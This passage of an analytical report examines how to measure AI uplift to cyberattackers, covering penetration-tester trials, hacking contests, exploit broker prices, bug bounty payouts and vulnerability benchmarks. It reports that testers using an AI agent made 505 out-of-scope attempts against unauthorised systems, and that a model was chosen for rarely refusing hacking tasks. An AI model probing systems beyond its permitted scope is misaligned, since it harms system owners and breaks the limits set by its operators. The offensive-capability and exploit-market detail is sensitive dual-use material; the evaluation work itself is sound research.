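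The cost and time figures might have been higher on fresh systems, because in at least one case a model saved time and money by finding and using progress that a different model had left on the target system. The challenges also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include people who can detect and counter an attack, since AI may be helping defenders too.

### Experienced testers on an open-ended task

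RAND gave its participants set challenges. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave more experienced people a task closer to a real intrusion. They recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly chose one from each pair to have AI. In a study this small, pairing prevents a few exceptional hackers from landing in one group and distorting the result.

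Each tester spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network. They received one starting address and a list of the networks they were allowed to attack. Outsiders could reach only the public-facing zone, so testers had to take over something in that zone before they could reach the three internal networks behind a firewall. The AI group used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. Yu and colleagues chose that model partly because it did not often refuse authorised hacking tasks.

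Testers reported any weakness they could demonstrate, rather than retrieving a flag. Experts scored each valid finding from 1 point (information with no demonstrated impact) to 8 points (complete takeover of a target). Yu and colleagues also ran the AI once without a human, under the same time limit.

| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
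| Mean number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Highest individual score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Obtained findings inside the network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both a higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 2,500 trials. The share of testers who reached the internal network was 15% without AI and 65% with it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95% interval of about 24 to 76 points, which is wide but well above zero.

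Yu and colleagues found a clear effect with a quarter as many people as RAND because the effect was much larger. Their testers had a newer model, an agent instead of a chatbot, enough experience to direct it, and a task that was neither too easy nor too hard for everyone. Any of these could explain why their result differed from RAND's, so the two studies together do not show that experts gain more from AI than novices.

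The 65% also depends heavily on one web application, which 12 of the 13 successful testers with AI used to get inside the network. If that application had been secure, some would probably have found another route, but the figure might have been far lower. Two of the three testers who got inside without AI used a flaw in a network gateway, and nobody in the AI group succeeded that way. Using the same model seems to lead people to the same flaws, so these 13 successes are weaker evidence about other networks than 13 successes by different routes would be.

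Together, the testers with AI found 104 distinct weaknesses. Those without AI found 62, including 16 that every AI-assisted tester missed. Eleven of those 16 were rated High or Critical. A tester without AI also got the highest score, so access to this model did not make up for the differences between individuals.

### Why counting findings misleads

The agent working alone scored 76 points, more than the average human with AI. It found 22 valid weaknesses, all in the public-facing zone. It kept investigating one web application and never reached an internal machine. One human tester started with the same application, saw that progress had stalled and sent the AI to a different one, which led into the network.

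Adding up points for each finding can rank a long list of separate weaknesses above a short route to something valuable. Suppose one tester finds ten High-severity flaws, worth 5 points each, on public websites that give no access to other systems, and scores 50. Another finds one such flaw, uses it to get into the internal network and takes over two servers worth 8 points each, and scores 21. An attacker who wants the company's data would prefer the second result, and so would a broker assembling an exploit chain.

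Counting findings can understate or overstate what an attacker can do. Humans with AI averaged 2.7 times as many findings as the unaided group, but were 4.3 times as likely to get inside. The agent alone found flaws but never got inside. A benchmark that totals the flaws a model discovers could therefore rank two models in the wrong order, even if it verified every flaw.

Counting unverified findings overstates how much AI helps. Experts rejected 25.5% of the AI group's 411 candidate findings, compared with about 19% of the unaided group's 139, because the evidence did not support them or they were not separate results. AI also increased minor findings by a larger proportion than serious ones. High and Critical findings made up 61% of the AI group's valid results and 73% of the unaided group's.

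Yu and colleagues interpret the agent's failure as a sign that humans and AI can achieve together what neither easily manages alone. The testers' logs partly support this, since several testers got inside after telling the AI to change direction or keep going when it had run out of ideas. But the agent was run only once, and seven of the 20 testers with AI also failed to get inside. An agent with the same 65% success rate would fail a single run 35% of the time.

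The failure also comes from a test of one model in one set-up. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network without human help. The two networks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but agents can get past the edge of a network. With a model that strong, the human might contribute much less than in Yu and colleagues' study.

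The table also shows that testers with AI made 505 out-of-scope attempts, against systems they had no permission to touch, compared with 8 by testers without AI. This is a serious fault in professional work and makes the AI's help less valuable. But an attacker isn't limited to permitted systems, so for them the same behaviour might only mean that they explore more targets.

### What contests and single cases can add

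Contests can include far more people than a trial, but the organisers don't decide who uses AI. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The headline figure is that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

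That figure is an average of the ratios for each challenge, so it gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and human teams 50%, a ratio of 1.2. On another, the rates are 5% and 1%, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3.1, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about 1.3 times as high. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the company reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7. Much of the headline gap seems to come from human teams that solved nothing, some of which may barely have tried.

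The larger problem is that teams chose their own category instead of being assigned at random, though Hack The Box calls the event a controlled comparison. A team that has connected an AI agent to a contest platform may be more skilled or more committed than a typical entrant, in which case it would have done better even without AI. Hack The Box also sells security training and uses the results to recommend more of it. Teams with AI did better in NeuroGrid, but the results can't be used to measure how much of their advantage came from AI.

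Comparing teams of similar rank can reduce the problem. The AI teams' advantage shrinks from 3.2 times among all teams to 2.3 times in the top 10% and 1.69 times in the top 5%, which fits the idea that AI helps weaker players most. But a team's rank depends on how it did in the contest, so AI may have moved weaker teams into the top group. If the company calculated the top 5% separately for each category, that group included only six AI teams.

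The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This is weak evidence that top humans were still ahead, because the best of 958 human teams would tend to beat the best of 120 AI teams even if the two groups were equally good. A more informative result is that every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges. The AI advantage was also greatest on medium-difficulty challenges, at 3.89 times, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones.

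Even the effect on speed is unclear. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average. Both report that the best AI teams were several times as fast as the best human teams. The overall speed gain is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much faster real attackers have become.

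At the other extreme, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a single reporter found a real flaw with two free AI models. Otto covers security for the news site CyberScoop but had no coding experience. Finding, testing and reporting the flaw took six hours. It was a cross-site request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in user's browser into making unwanted changes, in a WordPress plugin installed on more than 40,000 sites. An outside security company validated it within 24 hours, and it received a CVE entry.

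This is better evidence than a puzzle in one respect, because the flaw was real and not planted. It proves that a beginner with free tools can find a new vulnerability, but it does not give a success rate, since reporters rarely write about six-hour searches that find nothing. There was also no comparison with Otto working without AI. Otto would probably have found nothing without it, because Otto did not know what the relevant parts of the code were for, but the AI might also have failed on a different target. One of the models helped choose a promising kind of software, which counts as part of the uplift.

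Finding this flaw also fell far short of producing something a broker would buy. The flaw was in a plugin, not a phone or a browser, and Otto reported it without building a reliable attack. The case is evidence of a large uplift in discovering certain common kinds of flaw, but it provides little evidence about exploits for well-defended targets.

A comparison group helps show what AI adds only if its members are otherwise similar to the people using AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice using an AI hacking framework with 29 people who had taken part in a contest the year before. The novice's study lasted almost a year, so the result mixes what the novice learned in that time with what the AI contributed. With only one novice, the result also depends on that person's talent.

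### Problems that randomisation does not solve

Random assignment deals with self-selection, but the participants may still be unlike real attackers. Researchers cannot recruit ransomware gangs, so they use students, professionals or volunteers, who have different motives and constraints. They can also study only a few routes of attack, and one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Another, who was running a cybersecurity study, worried about the test environment: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

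How much a model helps an attacker depends on their skill with AI as well as their skill at hacking. A beginner may get little from a model in an afternoon but much more after six months of practice. If so, a trial that recruits people unfamiliar with AI would underestimate what committed attackers could gain. Training participants beforehand would reduce this problem, but the results would then describe trained users rather than the public.

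A control group without AI is becoming harder to maintain. Participants told not to use AI can often open a chatbot anyway, which would make the measured uplift too small. If participants normally rely on AI, the measured uplift could instead overstate how much AI has improved on older methods. In a separate survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, Yu and colleagues found that 95% had used AI tools for the work in the previous year. Without AI, such people may perform worse than they did before they had it, because they have lost practice or must improvise a new way of working.

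Participants also know whether they have AI, unlike patients in a drug trial who receive an identical-looking pill. Someone who expects the model to help may persist longer, and someone denied it may give up sooner. This distorts an estimate of the model's technical ability, but does not necessarily distort an estimate of how much AI helps real attackers, since they have expectations too.

The model can change during a trial. One interviewee saw a model start refusing requests it had previously accepted, after an update the researchers did not control. If some participants use the model before such a change and others after it, the trial no longer measures one product. Testing everyone in a single day would avoid this, but would leave no time for the weeks of preparation that a real intrusion may involve.

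The hardest problem to fix is how long trials take. Researchers can rerun a benchmark the day a new model appears, but a trial needs new participants because the old ones have already seen the tasks. RAND could re-test its challenges quickly because Claude Code did the work. Measuring how much the newer agent helps novices would mean recruiting another group, and attackers might be using a different model by the time that group finished.

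## Broker price lists as a measure of difficulty

Brokers set their prices without reference to AI tests, so their lists are an independent check on which targets are hard. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and $100,000 for a way into a Cisco firewall. These are only offers, and prices may not follow difficulty. If they do, an iPhone is about 70 times as hard to break into as the firewall, and a model that can break into one is far more dangerous than a model that can only break into firewalls.

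### What a broker offers to buy

Each line of a price list gives a target, a kind of attack and the most the broker will pay. Brokers offer the most for zero-click chains, which take over a device without its owner doing anything. They offer less for one-click chains, which need the owner to open a link or a file.

Zerodium published the first full broker price list in November 2015. It would pay the listed sums only for "exclusive, original, and previously unreported vulnerabilities", according to *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Paganini, 2015). The seller could not offer the flaw to anyone else or tell the software's maker. Crowdfense set similar terms in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that Crowdfense would consider only fully functional exploits, for which it paid between $10,000 and $9 million, and that it priced incomplete chains case by case.

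Zerodium said its payouts depended on the target's "popularity and security strength" and on the quality of the exploit, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers offered up to $500,000 for WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram zero-day exploits*. So by its own account, difficulty was only one factor in its prices.

Sellers may also receive less than the agreed price. Ellis reports that one former broker took a 15% to 17% commission, paid nothing in advance and spread part of the money over three to six months. Suppose a $1 million deal pays half on acceptance and the rest in five equal monthly instalments, which stop if the software's maker fixes the flaw. With a 10% chance of a fix each month, the expected payment is about $870,000, or about $740,000 after a 15% commission.

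### The public offers since 2015

The table shows the most that three brokers have advertised for remotely taking over a phone.

| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | $200,000 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
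| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |
| April 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |

Paganini gives the first iPhone price as $150,000, but The Register's *Zerodium triples iOS exploit bounty to $1.5M, doubles 'droid to $200k* (2016) gives $500,000, which fits other reports.

Of the three brokers, Crowdfense has the most recent price list. The security company TrendAI looked it up in April 2026, and ForkLog reported the same phone prices that spring. Crowdfense may have changed them since. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* treats Zerodium's prices as historical. SecurityWeek reported that in February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on two brokers, Operation Zero in Russia and Advance Security Solutions in the United Arab Emirates. Advance Security Solutions had also offered up to $20 million for smartphone exploits, according to SC Media.

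Excluding Operation Zero, the top iPhone price in the table rose fourteenfold from Zerodium's first list to Crowdfense's 2024 offer, or about 37% a year. This does not mean that iPhones became harder to break into at the same rate. Zerodium's top offer was still about $2.5 million in the mid-2020s, according to ForkLog, which says Zerodium could not compete with richer newcomers. Crowdfense's maximum rose from $3 million in SecurityWeek's 2019 report to $9 million in 2024. Both companies were buying exploits for the same phones, so difficulty alone cannot explain why Crowdfense raised its offers so much more than Zerodium did.

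### Recorded sales

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a companion to Ellis's essay, ranks price evidence in eight tiers. Sales confirmed in court come first, followed by leaked contracts, government disclosures and journalism with named sources. Broker price lists are sixth, below a single news report based on anonymous sources. The ranking is sensible, but AI agents helped compile the data and at least one date is wrong, so the older sales below are best treated as approximate.

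In 2007, the researcher Charlie Miller sold a Linux exploit to a US agency for $50,000. Another agency had offered $10,000 for the same exploit, and the buyer had offered eight times that, $80,000, if it worked on a particular version of Linux.

Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show how far bargaining could move a price. The company bought an Adobe Reader exploit for $80,500 after the seller asked for $100,000, and a Windows exploit for $95,000 after the seller asked for $150,000. It also bought Adobe Flash exploits for around $40,000 each without exclusive rights. The seller could sell those again, so the price one buyer paid may be only a fraction of what the exploit earned.

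Sales can also exceed list prices. In 2016 the FBI paid the Australian company Azimuth Security $900,000 for a way past the passcode of one locked iPhone, while Zerodium was offering $500,000 for a remote takeover. The FBI already had the phone, so it needed a different kind of exploit, and it had an urgent reason to buy.

The Chinese contractor i-Soon sold access rather than exploits. According to the indictment, it charged $10,000 to $75,000 per email account. Ellis also cites a price of about $55,000, from leaked company files, for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. The $7 million that Crowdfense offers for an iPhone chain would buy access to between 93 and 700 email accounts at i-Soon's rates. The chain can still be worth its price because the buyer can use it on many phones until someone detects it. If the buyer used it on 700 phones, it would cost $10,000 per phone.

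### What a Russian broker paid for stolen exploits

The best-documented sales to a broker that advertises its prices involved stolen exploit components. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a company that sells exploits to the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole eight components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker. The broker matches Operation Zero, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which describes the contracts in detail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* confirms the main sums.

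| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $4 million | Total promised in the contracts |
| $1.3 million | What Williams is known to have received |
| $35 million | Williams's estimate of what the employer lost on two of the eight tools |
| $11.3 million | Total restitution the court ordered |

The first contract, in April 2022, was for about $240,000. One in December 2023 promised $2 million, and one in June 2025 promised $500,000, split into a first payment of $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each. Williams had a separate contract for each tool, so the other five must have averaged roughly $250,000. The broker made its first payment after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if the code kept working. Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

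*Confirmed Historical Prices* compares Operation Zero's $20 million offer with the average of about $162,000 per component that Williams received, and concludes that the advertised price was 124 times the real one. The comparison is misleading because the offer was for a complete chain against a phone, whereas Williams sold components, and the court papers do not name their targets. The average also leaves out money promised but not yet paid.

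The $2 million contract allows a fairer comparison. Zero Day reports that, according to the court document, this sum "was consistent with a public bug bounty" the broker had advertised in September 2023. But if Williams received only $1.3 million for the eight tools, the broker never paid the $2 million in full. Zero Day notes that Williams may have received more.

The $35 million figure is weaker evidence of value. The U.S. Department of Justice presents it as a loss that Williams admitted causing, but Zero Day traces it to a guess Williams made about two tools during an FBI interview. Prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution. The court cancelled a private hearing at which the companies were to argue their losses, and in May 2026 it added $10 million to the $1.3 million it had already ordered. The evidence for those losses remains sealed.

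A large gap between the employer's loss and the thief's income is still plausible. Trenchant could sell a tool to several allied governments and charge them for upkeep, and it would lose that income if the tool leaked. Williams had not paid to develop the tools, so he could profit at almost any price. The sums in this case are therefore weak evidence of how hard the exploits were to make.

### Does a high price mean a hard target?

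Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, thought it did. "Prices are directly linked to the difficulty of making a full chain," Bekrar told Ars Technica in 2016. The economic argument for this view begins with competition. If brokers pay far more than a chain costs to build, more teams will build one and the price will fall. If they pay too little, teams will stop building them and the price will rise. The price should settle near the cost of making a replacement, including the cost of failed attempts:

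break-even price = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

If an attempt costs $1 million and succeeds half the time, a team needs $2 million per chain to break even. A new defence that halves the chance of success raises the figure to $4 million.

The cost of building an iPhone exploit chain seems to be of the same order as its listed price. Dowd counted about ten components in a chain in 2019, and DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said one exploit takes six to eighteen months of work. If each component took that long, a chain would need 5 to 15 years of one person's work. At an assumed $300,000 a year, that is $1.5 million to $4.5 million before counting failed attempts, compared with Crowdfense's listed price of $5 million to $7 million. The inputs are crude, but the estimate suggests that difficulty could explain much of the price.

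Broker prices measure difficulty only if buyers compete, prices stay close to replacement cost, demand is stable and the goods are comparable. Each of these conditions fails at least some of the time.

Competition among buyers is uneven. Miller's offers differed by a factor of eight because each agency bid privately. When more buyers enter the market, the price can rise with no change in the target. The Hacker News reported that in 2016 a rival broker, Exodus Intelligence, began offering more than $500,000 for iPhone exploits. By the end of September, Zerodium had tripled its own offer to $1.5 million. Apple had also just released a new version of iOS. The Register reports that Bekrar cited both demand and tougher security, so the increase cannot be attributed to either one alone.

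Some buyers also have to pay more because fewer researchers will sell to them. In September 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its price for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, citing high demand, according to SecurityWeek. Phones had not become a hundred times harder to break into. The company said the end user was a country outside NATO, and many Western researchers would refuse to supply such a customer or would risk prosecution if they did. Suppose a researcher can legally sell an exploit chain for $5 million and wants another $10 million to risk prison. Operation Zero must then offer $15 million for the same work. The offer may also have been partly advertising, since it cost nothing until someone delivered a chain. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that Operation Zero later cut the offer to $2.5 million. If correct, this would be another large price change without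 a matching change in how hard phones are to break into.

Prices can also stay well above replacement cost when few teams can build an exploit. A seller with no competitors can charge what the exploit is worth to the buyer, which depends on how many of the buyer's targets use the software. Suppose two browsers are equally hard to attack, and an exploit for either costs $200,000 to build. A spy agency might pay $1.5 million for the browser that most of its targets use and $300,000 for the other, so a sole seller could charge five times as much for the same work. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full chain against Chrome on a desktop computer and $300,000 for one against Firefox. Chrome may well be harder to attack, but it also has far more users, and the price list doesn't separate the two effects.

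Demand changes too, sometimes because of the broker's own purchases. Ars Technica reports that Zerodium offered $1 million for iPhone exploits in 2015, bought three and then halved its price. With three working exploits, it had less need of a fourth, even though the phones hadn't become half as hard to break into. Demand also depends on how many customers the broker has. Paganini reports that Zerodium's customers paid at least $500,000 a year for access to its exploits. Ten customers would bring in at least $5 million a year and twenty at least $10 million, so the broker could afford to pay more for the same exploit if it had more subscribers.

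Even prices for the same phone can be for different products. In 2016 Zerodium offered 7.5 times as much for an iPhone exploit as for an Android one, and Bekrar attributed the gap to a mixture of difficulty and demand. By 2019 the Android price had risen to 12.5 times its 2016 level and exceeded the iPhone price. Security Affairs reported that Zerodium credited better security, and CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) considered that a possible reason. But the 2016 price was for remotely taking control of the phone, while the 2019 price was for a zero-click chain that also stayed on the phone after a restart, so part of the increase paid for a more capable exploit.

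Difficulty still matters. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* attributes Zerodium's January 2019 increases to both growing demand and harder targets. Harder targets can also increase demand, because when one way into a phone closes, buyers lose the exploits that used it and need new ones. The price may therefore rise by more than the cost of the extra work of producing an exploit.

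Low-priced exploits provide some of the best evidence that price is linked to difficulty. Crowdfense's highest listed price for firewall and router exploits is $100,000, although these devices guard whole company networks and government spies often attack them. TrendAI calls such exploits underpriced for the access they provide. But if many people can build them, competition would keep the price near the cost of the work, however valuable the access. The low price would then suggest that firewalls are relatively easy to break into, not that attacks on them do little harm.

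### Using a list to judge AI results

Two brokers' lists should rank targets in roughly the same order if both reflect difficulty. TrendAI's copies of the lists allow a comparison.

| Target | Zerodium's last known price | Crowdfense, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android, zero-click chain | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Windows, zero-click attack | $1 million | $1 million |
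| Chrome, full chain | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

Both brokers price attacks on phones well above attacks on desktop software, but they disagree about which phone is worth more and whether Windows is worth more than Chrome. The prices also come in round numbers. Crowdfense offers the same $100,000 for remote attacks on products from seven makers, including Cisco, Fortinet and Huawei, though these products are unlikely to all be equally hard to break into. A fiftyfold price gap between a phone and a firewall probably reflects a real difference in difficulty, but a twofold gap might not.

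A rough ranking is still useful for interpreting AI tests. Irregular's difficulty bands for FrontierCyber did not reliably predict which tasks models would fail, and broker prices provide a separate estimate of which targets are hard, set by people with money at stake. These prices are a reason to be more impressed by a full takeover of a current phone than by a full takeover of a home router, for which Crowdfense offers $50,000.

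The AI result that most closely matches an item on a broker's price list is the browser exploit chain that GPT-6 Astra built in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI did not name the browser, so the price on Crowdfense's desktop list could be $300,000 for Firefox or $1.5 million for Chrome. Both figures assume that the chain was reliable enough for a broker and that nobody else had it.

The list gives almost no guidance for single flaws and partial exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test. It would be meaningless to value them at $54.3 million by multiplying them by Crowdfense's $300,000, because they include repeated successes on the same kinds of crash and none is a full chain. A broker wants one exclusive, working chain, and a second chain for the same browser is worth less to it.

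The same problem applies to flaws that models discover. Crowdfense offers $500,000 for an exploit that lets an attacker run code remotely on WordPress, the software behind many websites. The flaw Otto discovered with AI assistance was in a WordPress add-on and could be exploited only by tricking a logged-in user, so the $500,000 price is not an estimate of its value.

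## Bug bounty payouts as a measure of value

Companies that run bug bounties leave a fuller record of what they pay than brokers, who publish offers but keep nearly all their sales secret. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), companies using its platform paid researchers $81 million in the year to June 2025. Some benchmarks use bounties to price the flaws a model finds, so a result can be given as "$3,720" as well as "12.5% of flaws". The dollar figure adds useful information only if bounties reflect how much a flaw matters.

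### How a company sets a payout

Most programmes publish a maximum reward for each kind of flaw. Microsoft's programme for preview versions of Windows offers up to $8,000 for a flaw that gives a user more control over the computer than they should have, and up to $500 for one that only causes a crash (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, 2026). The company's staff check that each reported flaw is real and judge how severe it is.

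Programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. A researcher deciding whether to look for one therefore has to discount the advertised reward:

expected payment = reward × chance the report is valid × chance of being first

A bug report with a $3,000 reward, a 70% chance of being valid and a 60% chance of being first has an expected payment of $1,260. If many more people start searching with AI and the chance of being first drops to 20%, the expected payment falls to $420, even though the company still offers $3,000.

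Payouts also depend on an organisation's budget. Michiel Prins, HackerOne's co-founder, says that government, retail and telecoms programmes tightened their payouts between 2024 and 2025, while internet and cryptocurrency companies raised theirs sharply to attract researchers. Equally difficult flaws could therefore earn a researcher very different amounts in different industries.

The maximum payouts that bug bounty programs list are a poor guide to what researchers usually receive. Apple's top bounty of $2 million is about 1,800 times HackerOne's average of $1,090, mostly because the bounties are for different work. Apple offers the $2 million for a full exploit chain, whereas 96% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed test web applications, where a report often describes a single flaw. HackerOne's average is therefore also a poor guide to bounties for flaws in phones.

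### What companies usually pay

HackerOne counted about 84,900 valid reports in the year. Dividing $81 million by that number gives $954 per report, which is lower than the $1,090 average. The $1,090 figure probably leaves out valid reports that earned nothing, since some programmes accept reports without offering money.

A few large programmes paid most of the money. The ten largest accounted for 27% of it and the hundred largest for 63%.

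| Programmes | Total paid | Average per programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest | $21.6 million | $2.2 million |
| Next 90 | $29.8 million | $331,000 |
| Remaining 1,850 or so | $29.6 million | $16,000 |
| All | $81 million | $42,000 |

The overall average of $42,000 is not typical of either the large programmes or the small ones, and it depends heavily on a few companies' decisions. If the ten largest programmes halved their rewards and received the same reports, the platform's total would fall by 13%, even though the flaws would be just as hard to find.

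Researchers' earnings are also uneven. The median was $13,800, the mean was $39,500 and the top earner made about $1.08 million. If the mean covered everyone who earned a bounty, only about 2,050 people would have shared the $81 million, so HackerOne may have left many small earners out of the average. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) cites Luna, Allodi and Cremonini's 2019 analysis of activity on HackerOne and in Google's programme, but HackerOne's figures are much more recent.

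Individual rewards have the same long tail. The table shows what HackerOne reports for flaws of critical severity, the highest of its four levels.

| Industry | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $6,500 | $5,500 | $7,750 |
| Financial services | $5,000 | $7,107 | $15,000 |
| Retail | $5,000 | $6,263 | $20,750 |
| Computer software | $3,000 | $14,069 | $20,800 |
| Internet services | $9,000 | $30,988 | $100,000 |
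| Telecoms | $3,000 | $3,667 | $5,600 |
| Cryptocurrency | $60,000 | $488,467 | $2,000,000 |

In computer software, the mean reward is nearly five times the median because a few very large rewards pull it up. Valuing every critical software flaw at the mean of $14,069 would overestimate most of them.

These amounts may include advertised rewards as well as actual payments. The 95th percentile for cryptocurrency is $2 million, but HackerOne gives only $953,505 as that industry's total for the year. The industry totals may also be incomplete, since all seven add up to only about $31 million. For medium-severity flaws, the published mean and median are identical in every industry, which looks like an error. The general pattern of a few large rewards is credible, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

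### How BountyBench turns scores into dollars

BountyBench uses 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned someone a bounty, and the awards range from $10 to $30,485. Most flaws have one award for reporting the flaw and a smaller one, averaging about a quarter as much, for fixing it. Agents get up to three attempts at each of three tasks.

| Task | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Dollar value |
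|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The code and a test system, with no hint about the flaw | An exploit that works on the vulnerable version but not on the patched one | Reporting award |
| Exploit | The full bounty report | An exploit that passes a prepared check | None |
| Patch | The vulnerable code | A fix that stops the known exploit and leaves the software working | Fixing award |

In Detect, the agent has to demonstrate the flaw, which is a stricter test than whether its report sounds right. But the check counts only flaws already added to BountyBench's system, so an agent that finds a different, genuine flaw may get no credit. For Patch, BountyBench runs the software's own tests to rule out a "fix" that just deletes the faulty feature.

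The best detector in May 2025 was OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running the model o3. It found five of the 40 flaws (12.5%), worth $3,720. The best exploit score was 67.5%, and the best patch score was 90%. The models tested were far weaker than those of late 2026. Of the $9,700 that agents earned on Detect, $7,920 came from flaws published after the relevant model's training data ended, so memory does not explain most of the detections.

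Three agents each detected 5% of the flaws, but their dollar scores differed by a factor of 2.3. BountyBench does not list the awards behind every total, but the amounts suggest the following split.

| Agent | Flaws detected | Likely awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $900 and $125 | $1,025 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $900 and $450 | $1,350 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 | $900 and $1,500 | $2,400 |

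If this split is right, each agent found one $900 flaw, and the difference between their totals comes entirely from the other flaw each found. The dollar score adds some information, because a success rate would count every flaw equally. BountyBench's $1,500 awards all went to flaws that let an attacker run their own code, while its $125 awards went to medium-severity flaws. But each agent had only two successes, so one different finding could have reversed their order, and the totals are weak evidence that one agent was better than another.

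A single award could dominate a better agent's score. The reporting awards total a little over $60,000, and one flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, accounts for $30,485 of that. An agent that found only this flaw would detect 2.5% of the flaws but earn about half the money, roughly as much as an agent that found the other 39. Without the MLflow award, the mean reporting award falls from over $1,500 to about $780, close to the median of roughly $750.

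The same flaw distorted the Patch results. BountyBench's own simple agent, C-Agent, fixed 60% of the flaws with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total of $11,285, and 50% with GPT-4.1, for $4,420. The MLflow fix alone was worth $7,621. GPT-4.1's attempt at it blocked the attack but failed one of the 76 tests in one part of the software's test suite, so it earned nothing. If that test had passed, GPT-4.1 would have earned $12,041, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite fixing fewer flaws.

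Adding up dollars across agents is also misleading, because a real programme would not pay eight agents for the same report. When BountyBench counts each award only once, the agents' combined total falls from $9,700 to $5,825 for Detect and from $69,508 to about $14,794 for Patch.

### Newer results

Two studies from 2026 report higher detection rates on BountyBench, but neither gives dollar totals. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, February 2026) tested a system in which several agents propose possible flaws, criticise one another's proposals and try out exploits. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the system detected 20% of the flaws and exploited 65%. The same model in C-Agent detected 5% and exploited 47.5%, so much of the improvement came from how the agents worked together. The system's exploit score was still no higher than the best result of May 2025.

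A detection rate also leaves out false reports, which cost a company money to investigate. When Co-RedTeam used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about one in seven of its reports matched a listed flaw. Some of the others may have described real flaws missing from the list, but a company would have to check them all to find out.

The July results look like a much larger jump. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) used language models to write reusable rules for spotting common kinds of flaw, then scanned each project with those rules. Their system detected 44 of 46 flaws drawn from BountyBench. Ordinary coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 or one of several OpenAI models, found 27 to 31.

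These results do not show that detection rose from 20% to 96% in five months. Shakevsky and colleagues counted a success when a system reported a flaw equivalent to the known one, without requiring an exploit that passed BountyBench's check. They also told the coding agents to look for flaws in a particular file, which is easier than searching a whole project. By 2026, most of the flaws had been public for over a year, so a model could have learned about them in training. The scores are evidence that newer systems are good at recognising these flaws, but they can't be converted into the bounties a model would have earned.

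Kim and colleagues avoid some of these problems with DeepBinary, a benchmark in which agents look for unknown flaws and each flaw is given a dollar value. Agents search 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without its source code. For each flaw, they must submit a program that makes Windows crash and explain the cause. An automated judge reruns the program on fresh machines, removes duplicates and assigns Microsoft's maximum reward for that type of flaw. When the paper compares models, at most 11% of the findings could reflect knowledge of a published fix.

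OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ranked first on both measures, with 116 flaws worth an estimated $296,500. Claude Opus 5 ranked second on both, with 56 flaws worth $160,000. The two rankings differ below second place.

| Effect of the flaw | Microsoft's maximum | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a local user more control | $8,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Could let an attacker run code through network traffic or a disk image | $5,000 | 5 | 4 |
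| Leaks information | $2,000 | 4 | 13 |
| Causes a crash | $500 | 6 | 7 |
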